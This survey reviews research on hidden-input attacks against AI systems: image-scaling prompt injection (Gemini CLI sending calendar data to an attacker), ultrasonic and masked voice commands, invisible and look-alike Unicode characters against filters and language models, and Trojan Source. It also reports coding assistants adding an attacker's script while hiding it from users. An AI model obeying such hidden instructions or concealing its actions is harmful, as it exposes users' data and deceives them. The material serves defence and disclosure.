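Xiao and colleagues tried their attack on the image-recognition services that Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent offered in 2019. The services did not disclose how they resized pictures, but 150 test pictures were enough to cover the likely sizes and methods. The team then hid a photograph of a sheep in each of 935 pictures of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every picture "sheep" or "goat". Azure returned tags along with other kinds of description, and the tags for more than 60% of the pictures included "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

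People may not have overlooked all these sheep. The pictures measured 800 by 600 pixels, so the services shrank each side by a factor of roughly 2.3 to 3.6, and Quiring's participants missed most hidden subjects only at factors above five. Dark pictures are also hard to hide in bright ones, because dark dots stand out against white. When Xiao and colleagues reported the problem, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and began work on fixes, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions.

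A wrong label was about the worst result an attacker could get from these services. Current assistants can read text in a picture and act on it, so a hidden picture can contain a command. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025), the security company Trail of Bits describes its tests of such an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. A user gives the assistant a harmless-looking picture. When the system shrinks the picture, instructions appear in areas that had been dark. The model follows them and uses Zapier, a service that connects it to other applications, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

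The user never had to approve the email because the Zapier connection's default configuration let the assistant take every such action without asking. The resizing hid the instruction from the user, but the theft also depended on this setting.

Trail of Bits also got hidden text through to the model in Google's Vertex AI Studio, the Gemini website, Gemini's programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model worked from the reduced one, so even a careful user would have checked a different image from the one the model received.

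Trail of Bits lists the work among its 2025 vulnerability disclosures and names Gemini, Vertex AI and Genspark as the affected products. Its account doesn't include a reply from Google or Genspark or mention a fix. Users therefore can't tell from published information whether these products are now safe or still vulnerable in the same way.

Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling where it does not harm later analysis, but Trail of Bits advises against relying on the choice of scaling method. They may disagree partly because they hid different things. Quiring's attacks had to reproduce a whole photograph well enough for a classifier to recognise it, whereas Trail of Bits hid written commands. A command needs only a few legible strokes, which an attacker can put wherever the picture hides them best. A defence that blurs a hidden photograph might therefore still leave a command readable,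 though Quiring and colleagues did not test hidden text.

Trail of Bits would prefer services to limit the size of uploads rather than shrink pictures. Models that accept larger pictures also make the attack harder, because their pictures are shrunk less. Anthropic's larger limit of 2,576 pixels, for example, would reduce a 4,000-pixel side by a factor of only about 1.6, and an attacker would need a 12,880-pixel side to reach a factor of five. Where a service does resize pictures, Trail of Bits recommends showing a preview of the result. It considers the strongest protection to be requiring the user's explicit consent before text in a picture can start a sensitive action. This rule would also stop commands that arrive by other routes.

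### Ultrasound that a microphone turns into speech

Voice assistants are supposed to ignore ultrasound, which lies above the 20,000 hertz (20 kHz) limit of human hearing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, nevertheless gave phones and smart speakers spoken commands at these frequencies. They started with a steady ultrasonic tone of frequency f and made its strength rise and fall with the waveform of a spoken command, m(t):

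s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

With an ideal microphone, the filter that precedes sampling would remove all of this. Real microphones are slightly nonlinear, which means that they add a small amount of the signal's square:

output = A · s(t) + B · s(t)²

Because cos²(x) equals ½ + ½cos(2x), the squared part contains

B · (½ + m(t) + ½m(t)²)

along with tones at around twice the ultrasonic frequency. The filter removes those tones and the original ultrasound. It does not remove B · m(t), which is the spoken command at ordinary speech frequencies. The microphone has created an audible-range signal that was never in the room, and has done so before the filter could block the ultrasound. The remaining terms are a constant and some distortion.

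Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 16 kinds of device and seven speech systems, including Apple's Siri, Google Now and Amazon's Alexa, and it worked on nearly all of them. Their inaudible commands started a FaceTime call, switched a phone to airplane mode and manipulated the navigation system of an Audi. To see whether they could wake an assistant that responds only to its owner's voice, they trained a phone with one synthetic voice and tried 89 others, 35 of which worked.

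The range varied from 2 centimetres to 1.75 metres depending on the device, and noise reduced the success rate. An Apple Watch 20 centimetres or less from the speaker recognised "turn on airplane mode" 100% of the time in an office, but only 30% of the time with street noise. Song and Mittal reported longer ranges in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), with 100% success against an Android phone at three metres and 80% against an Amazon Echo at two. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes a later attack that used an array of ultrasonic speakers and worked at up to 7.6 metres.

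The claim that nobody can hear these commands depends mainly on the whole signal staying above the upper limit of human hearing, but speech spreads the signal to either side of the carrier tone. When Zhang and colleagues used a phone to transmit at 20 and 21 kHz, some of the sound leaked into the audible range and sounded like crickets. Someone nearby might also notice the assistant's spoken reply or a lit screen, although an attacker could first command the device to lower its volume and dim its screen.

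These devices were in use in 2017, so the results do not give a success rate for those on sale now. A newer speech model alone would not stop the attack, because the command is already ordinary speech by the time the model receives it. A better microphone could, and the iPhone 6 Plus already resisted well. Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that suppress ultrasound, or circuits that detect it and subtract the resulting command. They also trained a small classifier to recognise the distortion that the attack leaves in a recording. It sorted all 14 test clips correctly, which is encouraging, but 14 clips are far too few to estimate how often it would fail.

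### Commands under louder sounds

An attacker can also hide a command at frequencies that people can hear. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 compression uses masking to discard parts of a recording that listeners would not hear. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used MP3's model of hearing to decide where they could add sound.

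The method is a gradient attack, as with pictures, but it makes each change smaller when there is less room below the hearing threshold at that moment and frequency. In one example, a person hears a sentence about the schedule and cost of a Disney project, while Kaldi, then a widely used speech recogniser, transcribes it as "I am a space invader coming for you".

Schönherr and colleagues report success in up to 98% of cases, but the attack became less reliable as they made it quieter. They measured reliability with the word error rate, the number of missing, extra and wrong words divided by the number of words in the intended command. With no limit on audible noise, the rate was 1.4%. When changes could exceed the estimated hearing threshold by 20 decibels, it was 36.4%. When changes could not exceed the threshold, the rate for speech was above 100%, because Kaldi added words that were not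 in the command. Some individual attacks still worked under this strictest limit. Music hid the changes better than speech did.

In listening tests, nobody could make out the hidden commands, and people understood the original words as well as before. But listeners could often tell that something was wrong with the sound. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 mostly young listeners rated original recordings as clean 82% of the time and recordings with masked attacks as clean only 36% of the time. They did not correctly identify any words in the masked commands. A reviewer who hears slight noise in a voice message has many innocent explanations for it.

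Repeated listening helps people notice hidden commands. The volunteers in *Disappeared Command* (2022), a study that covered commands with music and other sounds, knew only to listen and report what they heard. Three of them picked up the hidden command on a second hearing. The study notes that hidden content becomes easy to guess after several hearings and that people who know what to expect have an advantage, but a reviewer who plays each recording once has neither form of help.

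Schönherr and colleagues had full access to the recogniser and fed their files directly into it, without a loudspeaker, room or microphone. This is closer to an attack through an uploaded voice message than to one on a smart speaker. Their result also depends on the particular recogniser, so it can't be carried over to the audio language models of 2025 and 2026, which take sound and text together and can act on what they receive. Public evidence on conversion attacks against these newer models is thin. Trail of Bits listed voice AI as a subject for future work, and Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a conference talk on the same research, included audio transformations among the processing steps that could allow prompt injection.

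### The copy a reviewer would need

To find a picture hidden by resizing, a reviewer has to look at the reduced copy that the service gave the model. A thumbnail from other software may not show the hidden picture, because the attack is designed for one size and one scaling method. Software can help choose which pictures to inspect by comparing the range of brightness values before and after shrinking. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the similarity was 0.96 for an ordinary picture, on a scale where 1 is identical, and 0.50 for the sheep that became a wolf.

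A reviewer in the room cannot hear an ultrasonic command, so they need the device's own recording, which contains the command at speech frequencies that a person can hear. Zhang and colleagues played back stored commands to examine what an Amazon Echo had received.

A masked command stays hidden even in the converted copy because the louder sound still covers it. The reviewer would also need the transcript to compare the sentence about the Disney project with the line about the space invader.

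## Invisible and look-alike characters that defeat text filters

A pixel can become one step darker without anyone noticing, but changing a letter produces a typo or a different word, as when "hate" becomes "ate". Attacks on text models therefore relied for years on misspellings and paraphrases, which readers could see. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that instead change how a computer stores a text without changing how it looks, as in the paper's own title, which contains 1,000 invisible characters.

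Criminals were already using such tricks in July 2000, when they collected passwords through the address "paypaI.com", which ends in a capital I instead of a lowercase L. By 2018 they had also put invisible characters in extortion emails and in phishing links that got past the security checks of Microsoft's Office 365.

### Four ways to store the same word

Boucher and colleagues describe four manipulations. The table applies each of them to the word "spam".

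| Manipulation | Characters in the file | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| None | s, p, a, m | spam |
| Invisible character | s, p, (zero-width space), a, m | spam |
| Homoglyph | s, p, Cyrillic a, m | spam |
| Reordering | (direction control), m, a, p, s | spam |
| Deletion | s, p, x, (backspace), a, m | spam |

A zero-width space is an invisible character that takes up no room in a line. If "spam" has one in the middle, a reader still sees four letters, but the tokenizer receives five characters. A filter that looks up the altered word in its vocabulary no longer finds it.

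*Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) explains that the effect depends on the software. A filter that processes whole words may replace the unfamiliar string with a general marker for unknown words, or drop it. Either way, the model never receives the word "spam". A filter that processes single letters still receives s, p, a and m. If it also drops characters it does not know, it recovers the original word and the attack fails. Many newer tokenizers cut an unfamiliar string into shorter pieces, so the model might receive "sp" and "am" with the inserted character between them.

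Homoglyph attacks replace characters with look-alikes rather than adding new ones. When Boucher and colleagues replaced one Latin "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter that looks like it, Google Translate stopped recognising the company's name and gave the Russian word for "father". The attack depends on the font, because a designer can draw the two letters differently, but in common fonts they usually look the same.

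Reordering uses Unicode control characters that switch the direction of text, which exist so that right-to-left languages such as Arabic and Hebrew can be mixed with left-to-right ones such as English. These characters can make a stored "maps" appear as "spam". In one of Boucher and colleagues' examples, a person sees a request to send money to account 1234, but the file stores the digits as 4321, and the French translation names account 4321.

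Deletion controls, such as the backspace, make display software hide a neighbouring character that is still in the file, and the model processes that character along with the rest. This is the hardest of the four to use, because text copied from a screen usually doesn't include the hidden characters. An attacker generally has to submit the raw text directly to the system.

### Searching for effective positions

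An invisible character in an unimportant word may not change a model's output. Boucher and colleagues used differential evolution to find positions where it would. This search method requires only the ability to submit texts and see the model's outputs, whereas the gradient attacks on images require the model's weights.

The program starts with 32 random ways of placing the permitted number of changes. It submits all 32 versions and gives each a score. Against a toxicity filter, the score can be how far the toxicity rating falls. Against a translator, it is the number of single-character edits that separate the new translation from the original one. The program then makes a challenger for each placement, using three others:

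v = a + F · (b − c)

Here a, b and c are lists of numbers that describe where the changes go, and F sets how large a jump the search makes. The program builds a new candidate by taking some numbers from v and the rest from an existing placement. The candidate replaces that placement if it scores at least as well. Good positions are therefore kept and spread through the group, and after about ten rounds the program returns the best version it has found.

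That comes to roughly 350 submissions for one sentence. The search took an average of 18 seconds against a toxicity classifier from IBM and about seven minutes against a translation model from Facebook. Boucher and colleagues also ran the search against a model that returned only its final label, without a confidence score. With five changes, the best success rate was 79.6%, compared with 80.0% when the search could use the scores. Withholding the scores therefore gives a service little protection.

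### The 2021 tests on commercial services

Boucher and colleagues attacked eight systems that performed five tasks: translation, toxicity detection, sentiment analysis, finding names in a text, and judging whether one sentence contradicts another. Five were open models, and three were commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's translator, and Google's toxicity detector, Perspective. A single change could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and three changes could make most of the models useless. Every system was vulnerable to at least three of the four manipulations.

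In one example, a detector rated the sentence "You are a coward and a fool" 96.8% toxic. With deletion controls added, the sentence looked the same but scored 8.2%. Like image perturbations, these attacks transfer between systems. Texts that the search had prepared for Google's translator also damaged Microsoft's translations, and vice versa.

The 80% success rate in the previous section is for attacks that tried to force a chosen answer from the model that compares two sentences. That model has only three possible answers, and Boucher and colleagues tried to force each of them in turn, including the correct one, so changing nothing would count as a success about a third of the time. For the model that finds names, the best rate was 90.2%, but an attack counted as successful if even one piece of the output received the chosen label.

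Invisible characters had no effect on three of the open models, including IBM's toxicity classifier. Boucher and colleagues think the tokenizers probably discarded these characters or the training texts contained them. Homoglyphs, reordering and deletion still cut the IBM classifier's performance by up to 75%. So even if a supplier says its filter ignores zero-width characters, the filter may still be vulnerable to the other three attacks.

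Pajola and Conti used a much cruder attack. They took 1,094 hateful tweets, picked out the negative words with a free sentiment tool and put invisible characters inside them. They did not search for the best positions or tailor the attack to each service. Of 12 services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, 11 gave different results, and eight of those were heavily affected. One invisible character per negative word reduced the tweets' median negativity on Microsoft's sentiment service from 0.95 out of 1 to 0.24. The median on Amazon's sentiment service stayed the same throughout.

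The two hate-speech detectors in this study mostly withstood the attack. Adding one character to each negative word lowered the median toxicity score from 0.95 to 0.84 for Perspective and from 0.99 to 0.97 for Microsoft's detector. Pajola and Conti suggest that these services process text letter by letter because they have to handle the spelling of online comments. Their own small models support this explanation. On negative tweets, the attack raised the error rate of a word-based network from 6.9% to 37.8%, while the error rate of a letter-based network that ignored unknown characters fell from 5.3% to 3.7%.

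These results describe the services as they were in 2021, and the companies may have changed them since. Pajola and Conti informed all four before publishing.

### Altered text that people can still read

Attackers can also use visible changes, because people read damaged text well. Pajola and Conti cite a 2008 experiment by the psychologists Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras on words with digits in place of letters, published as "R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5". Most people can read this title without much effort, but a filter that looks up whole words will not recognize any of the four.

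Simple visible changes still worked against hate-speech detectors some years later. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) tested look-alike letters, typing errors and underscores. The underscores significantly weakened Perspective and the open-source detector HateSonar, probably because both detectors split sentences into words only at spaces.

A moderator who sees a post full of digits and underscores can guess that someone is trying to get around the filter, but the four manipulations in *Bad Characters* leave no such clue.

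### Spam text messages in 2026

An attack on stored characters works outside the laboratory only if the characters survive transmission. Phones and networks might strip or replace them, or display them as boxes. Salman, Islam and colleagues checked this in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) before they tested any spam filter. They sent ten messages of each type from a Samsung phone to another Samsung and to an iPhone, both as ordinary SMS and over RCS, its internet-based successor. Messages with invisible characters and with homoglyphs arrived intact and looked the same on both phones. Reordering failed because the messaging app corrupted the direction control while the sender was still typing. They did not test deletion controls.

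They then sent spam to three filtering apps: Mezo on Android, and SMS Shield and VeroSMS on the iPhone. The table gives the share of spam messages each app detected.

| App | Unaltered | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs | Visible extra spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 42.6% | 41.2% | 47.3% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 45.2% | 42.7% | 51.4% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 46.3% | 40.4% | 54.8% |

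Extra spaces inside suspicious words did nearly as much damage as the hidden changes. Invisible characters and homoglyphs help the spammer mainly by keeping the message professional-looking. A bank's name with a gap in the middle might put off the recipient, even if it gets past the filter.

The apps judged only the content of each message. Salman and colleagues used a new SIM card so that no app could recognise the sender, and they made sure each message reached the phone. Mobile operators also check who is sending, how often and by what route, so the share of such spam that reaches people in practice may be lower than these figures imply. The apps' developers had not replied six months after Salman and colleagues notified them.

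Of seven publicly available research models, six detected more of the spam with invisible characters than any of the apps did, but only two detected more of the spam with homoglyphs. The weakest model detected 99.7% of the unaltered spam but only 17.6% of the same messages with invisible characters. Another model's detection rate fell from 97.7% to 91.3% with invisible characters and to 31.9% with homoglyphs. The most effective manipulation therefore depends on the model, and an attacker who does not know the model can try both.

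Salman and colleagues also trained their own detector, based on the language model BERT. It caught 99.0% of unaltered spam, 94.9% of spam with invisible characters and 41.3% of spam with homoglyphs. Adding altered messages of every type to its training raised the homoglyph figure to 99.5%, but this tested the detector only on tricks it had been trained on. When the extra training covered only invisible characters and inserted letters, the detector caught 79.7% of the homoglyph messages. It caught nearly all messages with other kinds of misspelling that were missing from its training, but letters from a foreign alphabet were too different from the examples it had seen.

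Another defence is to run several detectors and block a message if any one of them flags it. A trio that included the partly trained detector caught about 90% of homoglyph messages. But a false alarm from any detector also blocks a message, and these errors add up quickly when most messages are legitimate. The fully trained detector wrongly flagged only 0.82% of legitimate messages in testing. If 5% of all messages are spam, about one in seven of the messages it flags would be legitimate, according to Salman and colleagues. At twice that false-alarm rate, it would be nearly one in four. People expect their bank's login codes to arrive, so a provider can't let its filter block messages too readily.

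### Harmless text hidden in phishing mail

In May 2026 the email security company Sublime Security described phishing messages that contained long stretches of harmless text in a font too small to read. The trade publication IT Brew reports that one message contained an Adidas newsletter and another an entire romance novel. The recipient sees a short phishing email, but an AI filter that processes the underlying text also receives the hidden text, so the suspicious lines are only a small part of its input. The senders apparently hope that the filter will classify the message as harmless because most of its text is. Early spammers used the same kind of padding, often in plain view.

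Whether the tactic works on current filters is unknown. "We did not see it work," Luke Wescott, a threat detection engineer at Sublime, told IT Brew, though he could imagine circumstances in which it would. He had first noticed it about three months before the interview and had seen a few dozen distinct cases that week, so attackers evidently consider it worth trying. But Sublime sees only the mail that its own products examine, and it might never have noticed a message that completely fooled a filter.

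Other senders hide commands in their emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda reported on 7 October 2026. The visible message looked like internal correspondence and had a password-protected attachment, which security software has trouble inspecting. Hidden instructions to the recipient's AI assistant could make it present the email as legitimate or urgent when it summarised the inbox. This is instruction injection aimed at the assistant's summary, whereas Sublime's padding contains no command and is aimed at the filter. Zero-width characters, which can carry a whole message to a language model as well as break up a word, were among the hiding methods that Barracuda often found. The company did not say how widespread the campaign was.

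### What a moderator can learn by reading

Suppose a moderator opens an abusive post that a toxicity filter let through. Inspecting the text for tampering reveals nothing, because it looks exactly like a post the filter would have blocked. But if the moderator checks whether the filter should have allowed the post, they will find the mistake and can correct it without knowing anything about Unicode.

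The moderator still doesn't know why the filter failed, since filters often fail for ordinary reasons. By Mezo's figures, if 100 of 1,000 spam messages contained invisible characters, the app would miss about 94 of the 900 ordinary messages and 57 of the 100 altered ones. Someone who read all 151 missed messages could not tell which had been altered. They would probably conclude that the filter needs more training on similar spam, but that might not fix the misses caused by invisible characters, which make up more than a third of the total.

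A moderator who tries to reproduce the error by retyping the post can end up more confused, because the retyped text lacks the hidden characters and the filter correctly blocks it. Copying and pasting normally keeps invisible characters and homoglyphs but tends to lose deleted characters. The reliable method is to have software examine the stored characters, which takes an instant and can't be done by reading the post.

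A decision check also assumes that the reviewer can read the original. Large platforms receive posts in languages that none of their moderators speak, and the moderators then rely on machine translation. Boucher and colleagues imagine a government that wants to incite violence against a minority and uses hidden characters against both the toxicity filter and the translator. Pajola and Conti added invisible characters to the English sentence "I wanna kill you", and Google Translate turned it into the Italian "ti voglio bene", which means "I love you". They could not control the wrong translation, so this one was an accident. But an Italian moderator who compared it with the filter's verdict would have agreed that the post was harmless.

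Search engines create a similar problem, because nobody can review a document that a search does not return. When Boucher and colleagues searched Google for "The meaning of life", they got about 990 million results. Until they reported the problem, the same phrase with 250 invisible characters added returned none. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later manipulated results on both Google and Bing. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the method against automated fact-checkers, which first have to retrieve evidence about a claim. The alterations often affected names and main verbs, which connect the evidence to the claim, and so made the evidence harder to retrieve.

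Boucher and colleagues suggest that a dishonest company could treat its financial filings in this way. An analyst who opened the right page would see the bad news, but the specialist search engine analysts use to find such pages might never list it.

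## Invisible instructions to language models and in source code

An invisible character in the middle of a word can make a filter misread it. A long enough series of invisible characters can also spell out a message that a language model may decode and follow, while a person sees only an ordinary sentence.

### Writing with characters that draw nothing

Unicode's tag characters are the easiest invisible characters to write with, because they include a version of every English letter, digit and punctuation mark in ASCII, as well as the space. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* lists some by their official names, such as "tag Latin small letter g". Unicode first used them to mark the language of a text and later reused them in some emojis. Software that does not support them draws nothing in their place, so someone can convert a whole sentence into tag characters, one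 for one, and hide it between two visible words.

Variation selectors are invisible characters that normally choose between two versions of a symbol, such as a plain heart and a coloured one. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so each can stand for one byte of hidden data. Another method needs only two invisible characters, one for 0 and one for 1. At eight binary digits per character, a 12-character message takes 96 invisible characters. *Sneaky Bits*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, shows that two characters are enough to hide any data, though the result is bulky, with the letter A taking up 24 bytes instead of one.

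A defender needs to block more than a short list of characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a plain-text table, and found that 130 left no visible trace in any of them. The 235 did not include variation selectors, which Unicode categorizes separately. Some of the 130 may still appear as a symbol or a gap in other programs.

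Each tag character is the same numerical distance from the letter it mirrors, so to a language model the hidden sentence is a substitution cipher with a very regular key. Rehberger suspects that models learned to read it because their training data contained tag characters. The two-character method is harder because a model has to divide a long string into groups of eight and convert each group without losing its place. A model that can run programs can do this with a few lines of Python.

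### Demonstrations from 2024 onwards

In January 2024 Riley Goodside showed that harmless-looking text pasted into ChatGPT could contain invisible instructions. ChatGPT followed them and made a picture with the image generator DALL-E. A few days later, Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* introduced a program that writes and reveals text in tag characters. Rehberger pointed out that models can also produce invisible text, so a reply might contain private data that the user unknowingly copies somewhere else. He also saw a problem for systems that ask a person to approve an AI's actions, because someone who approves or forwards a text also approves or forwards whatever is hidden in it.

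Rehberger later used tag characters in attacks on Microsoft Copilot and a few other chatbots. Some vendors then fixed the problem in their programming interfaces, before the text reaches the model, but others did not. In early 2025 the security company Trend Micro reported that a standard test with tag characters succeeded against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 87.5% of attempts, against a later version of the same model in 56.25%, and against the older Claude 3 Opus in 12.5%. Every figure in its table is a multiple of 1/32, allowing for rounding, so the company may have made only 32 attempts per model. Trend Micro also sells a filter that cut all the rates to zero. Still, the older Claude models in the table were all less vulnerable than either version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, possibly because they were worse at decoding the characters.

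The same weakness turned up in coding agents, which can change files and run commands. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes how Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, treated invisible tag characters as instructions until Sourcegraph fixed the problem in 2025. Rehberger says many applications have this problem if they use a model that understands tag characters, such as Claude. If developers don't filter out the characters, their applications are exposed to however the model responds to them.

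### Reverse CAPTCHA

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether language models respond to text that people cannot see. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and hid a short command in each, such as an order to reply "violet" when that was not the answer to the visible question. He encoded the commands either in tag characters or in binary, with two zero-width characters as the digits. He counted a model as complying only if it gave the hidden answer without also answering the visible question.

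He also varied how much he told the model. In some trials he gave no hint. In others he used the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, to state which invisible characters were present and that they encoded an instruction. A fuller hint explained the encoding. He tested each model under all these conditions with and without a tool for running Python, producing 8,308 outputs in total. The table gives each model's compliance rate over all the trials with a hidden command.

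| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

These averages overstate the danger from an ordinary document, because six of the eight kinds of trial included a hint. With no hint and no Python, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With Python but no hint, the rates ranged from 0% to 11%. They approached 100% only when a susceptible model had both Python and a hint. Someone who hides text in a web page or an email normally can't add a hint to the system prompt, but Graves argues that some attackers could supply one another way, for example in a plug-in description that the model reads before using the plug-in. He treats the hinted trials mainly as a measure of what models can decode, and the unhinted ones as a measure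 of what they do on their own.

The two companies' models differed in which encoding they responded to. With Python and a hint, Claude Opus 4 obeyed every command in tag characters but only 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 obeyed about 70% of the zero-width commands and almost none in tag characters. Graves suggests that the companies' tokenizers treat the characters differently, but he did not inspect the tokenizers. OpenAI might also have removed tag characters before they reached the model. That would explain why Python did not help GPT-5.2 read them, since converting tag characters takes a simpler program than converting binary digits.

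Graves also tried wording the hidden command like a typical attack, with an order to ignore all previous instructions. Compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, so these models may have learned to distrust such language. Compliance rose from 43.7% to 59.6% for Sonnet 4, but this may be due to the hint, because the attack wording always came with the full hint, whereas the figures for the neutral wording appear to include the trials with no hint. The decreases for the other two models are more convincing because they occurred despite the full hint.

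The safest response is to remove the invisible characters before the model receives them. Few texts need tag characters, so removing them does little harm. Deleting all zero-width characters, however, would damage legitimate text, because several Indian scripts and many emojis use them. Graves recommends filters that look for the long, regular sequences that an encoded message requires. Rehberger similarly suggests flagging any message with many invisible characters.

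### Resistance in newer models

Newer models have replaced all five in Graves's study, and their developers have trained them to resist prompt injection in general. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5's resistance and reported the results in the model's system card in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

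Neither figure is specific to invisible characters. A model trained not to follow instructions from a web page will probably also refuse instructions it decodes from tag characters, since the encoding doesn't make the source more trustworthy, though this is an inference. Such training does less against data injection, which gives the model no instruction to refuse. Graves's rates for 2025 models seem to be the latest public figures on invisible characters, so an organisation using a newer model would have to run its own test.

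### Code that reads differently on the screen

Software teams rely on human reading more than almost anyone else who handles text. A colleague reads a programmer's proposed change before it becomes part of the program. This review can catch very small alterations, as when experienced developers noticed an attempt to plant a backdoor in the Unix kernel by changing a double equals sign to a single one.

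*Trojan Source*, a 2021 paper by Boucher and Anderson, described how to hide a change to source code from everyone who reads it. The attack uses the characters that control text direction, one of the four manipulations in *Bad Characters*, earlier work that Boucher also led. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the computer, processes characters in the order the file stores them, but an editor displays them in the order set by the direction controls. With enough of these controls, an attacker can make a line of code display as a different line that also looks valid.

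Compilers normally reject control characters among a program's commands, but accept almost anything inside comments, which are notes for human readers, and strings, which are text the program handles as data. The rules for displaying text don't depend on where a comment or string ends. A control character inside a comment can therefore move words across the comment's boundary on the screen, so that a command looks like part of the comment or part of the comment looks like a command.

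In one example, a short Python program gives Alice a bank balance of 100 and appears to subtract 50. The word "return", which makes a function stop, appears on screen to be part of a comment. In the stored order it comes after the comment, so the function stops before the subtraction and Alice keeps her 100. The same method can put a security check inside a comment while the screen shows it as active code.

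Boucher and Anderson made the attack work in all 12 languages they tried, including C, Java, JavaScript and Python. Only Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, already had a partial defence, and they got around it with a different set of control characters. In ten of the languages, they could also create two functions whose names looked the same because one contained a homoglyph. An attacker could use this to create a lookalike of a common password function that does the expected job but also sends the password elsewhere.

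A careful programmer might still notice signs of the attack. Editors usually show comments in a different colour, and some attacks produced odd colouring in some editors. The cursor also jumps when someone moves through an affected line one character at a time. Boucher and Anderson expected most reviewers to miss or ignore these signs, though they did not test this on people. They also noted that an attacker could test the editors a company uses and choose the version of the attack that leaves the fewest traces.

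A program can easily find the controls. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, searched more than a billion changes that users had made public between January and mid-October 2021. It found 7,444 with suspicious direction controls, or at most one in about 134,000. Of these, 98.8% were false alarms, such as badly formed text in languages that run from right to left. The rest included deliberately obscured JavaScript and a test example from a security tool, but Boucher and Anderson describe no clear case of sabotage. The alarms were rare enough for a team to examine each one.

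Boucher and Anderson told 19 companies and organisations about the problem before publishing, and nine committed to a fix. GitHub and the editor Visual Studio Code added warnings and made the controls visible. The Rust compiler now stops with an error, and the GCC compiler issues a warning. The developers of Java replied that this was a matter for code editors. Anyone who reviews Java in a program that does not display the controls can still miss them, so Boucher and Anderson advise companies to scan code automatically before they build it into a product.

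Direction controls can also mislead a person supervising a coding agent. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that someone who approves a request to run a command with administrator rights may be approving a different command from the one on the screen. These requests are short and frequent, and they may appear in a plain window without the protections that editors added after 2021.

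### Language models as readers of altered code

Many teams now also have a language model review code. This might help against Trojan Source, because a model, like a compiler, receives the characters in their stored order. Wen, Zhu and Chen tested three models of that time in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), using code altered with the four manipulations from *Bad Characters*. They paired 300 JavaScript solutions to programming exercises with correct descriptions and asked the models whether each solution matched its description. The models could answer only "Yes" or "No", and the researchers always counted "Yes" as correct. All three models were right every time on unaltered code.

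A GPT-3.5 model from June 2023 did worse on altered code as the alterations increased. It answered "Yes" 65.7% of the time when the experimenters had inserted invisible characters into a fifth of the text, and 16.3% of the time when they had reversed the stored order of all the code. GPT-4o, from May 2024, almost always answered "No" to altered code, even when little of it had changed, and did not answer "Yes" more than 2.3% of the time in any condition.

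Wen and colleagues first planned to treat "No" as a failure to understand the code, but later thought GPT-4o might be detecting the special characters and rejecting the code because of them. They could not tell which from the one-word answers. "No" may also be correct, because code stored backwards, or with extra characters inside its commands, generally won't run, even if it looks perfect on the screen. An unexpected "No" about code that looks correct would give a reviewer good reason to examine the stored characters. The experiment provides weaker evidence about a real Trojan Source attack, in which the stored code does run and only a few words are out of place, and no direct evidence about the models of 2026.

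### Hidden commands in rule files

Coding assistants often work from a rule file, which describes how a team wants its code written. Programmers share these files and copy them from public collections. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an attack that the company Pillar Security tested on both assistants. The researchers wrote a rule file that looked like ordinary advice about web pages and used invisible characters to hide further instructions in it. Then they asked the assistant for a simple web page.

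The page it produced loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled. The hidden text described the script as a security requirement and included an instruction not to mention it. SC Media, a trade publication, reports that both Copilot and Cursor added the script without mentioning it in their replies. Karliner gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the attack could work. A rule file also stays in a project and affects every later request by anyone on the team. Someone who copies the project to start another usually copies the rule file too.

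A reviewer could have checked for this attack at two points. Reading the rule file when it arrived would not have helped, because GitHub's review page did not show the hidden characters. But the added script was visible in the web page the assistant delivered, and anyone who knew what the page needed could have asked why it loaded a file from an unfamiliar site. Karliner therefore recommends checking generated code for unexpected links to outside sources. That works for a short page, but a programmer who has asked for hundreds of lines may not read them all.

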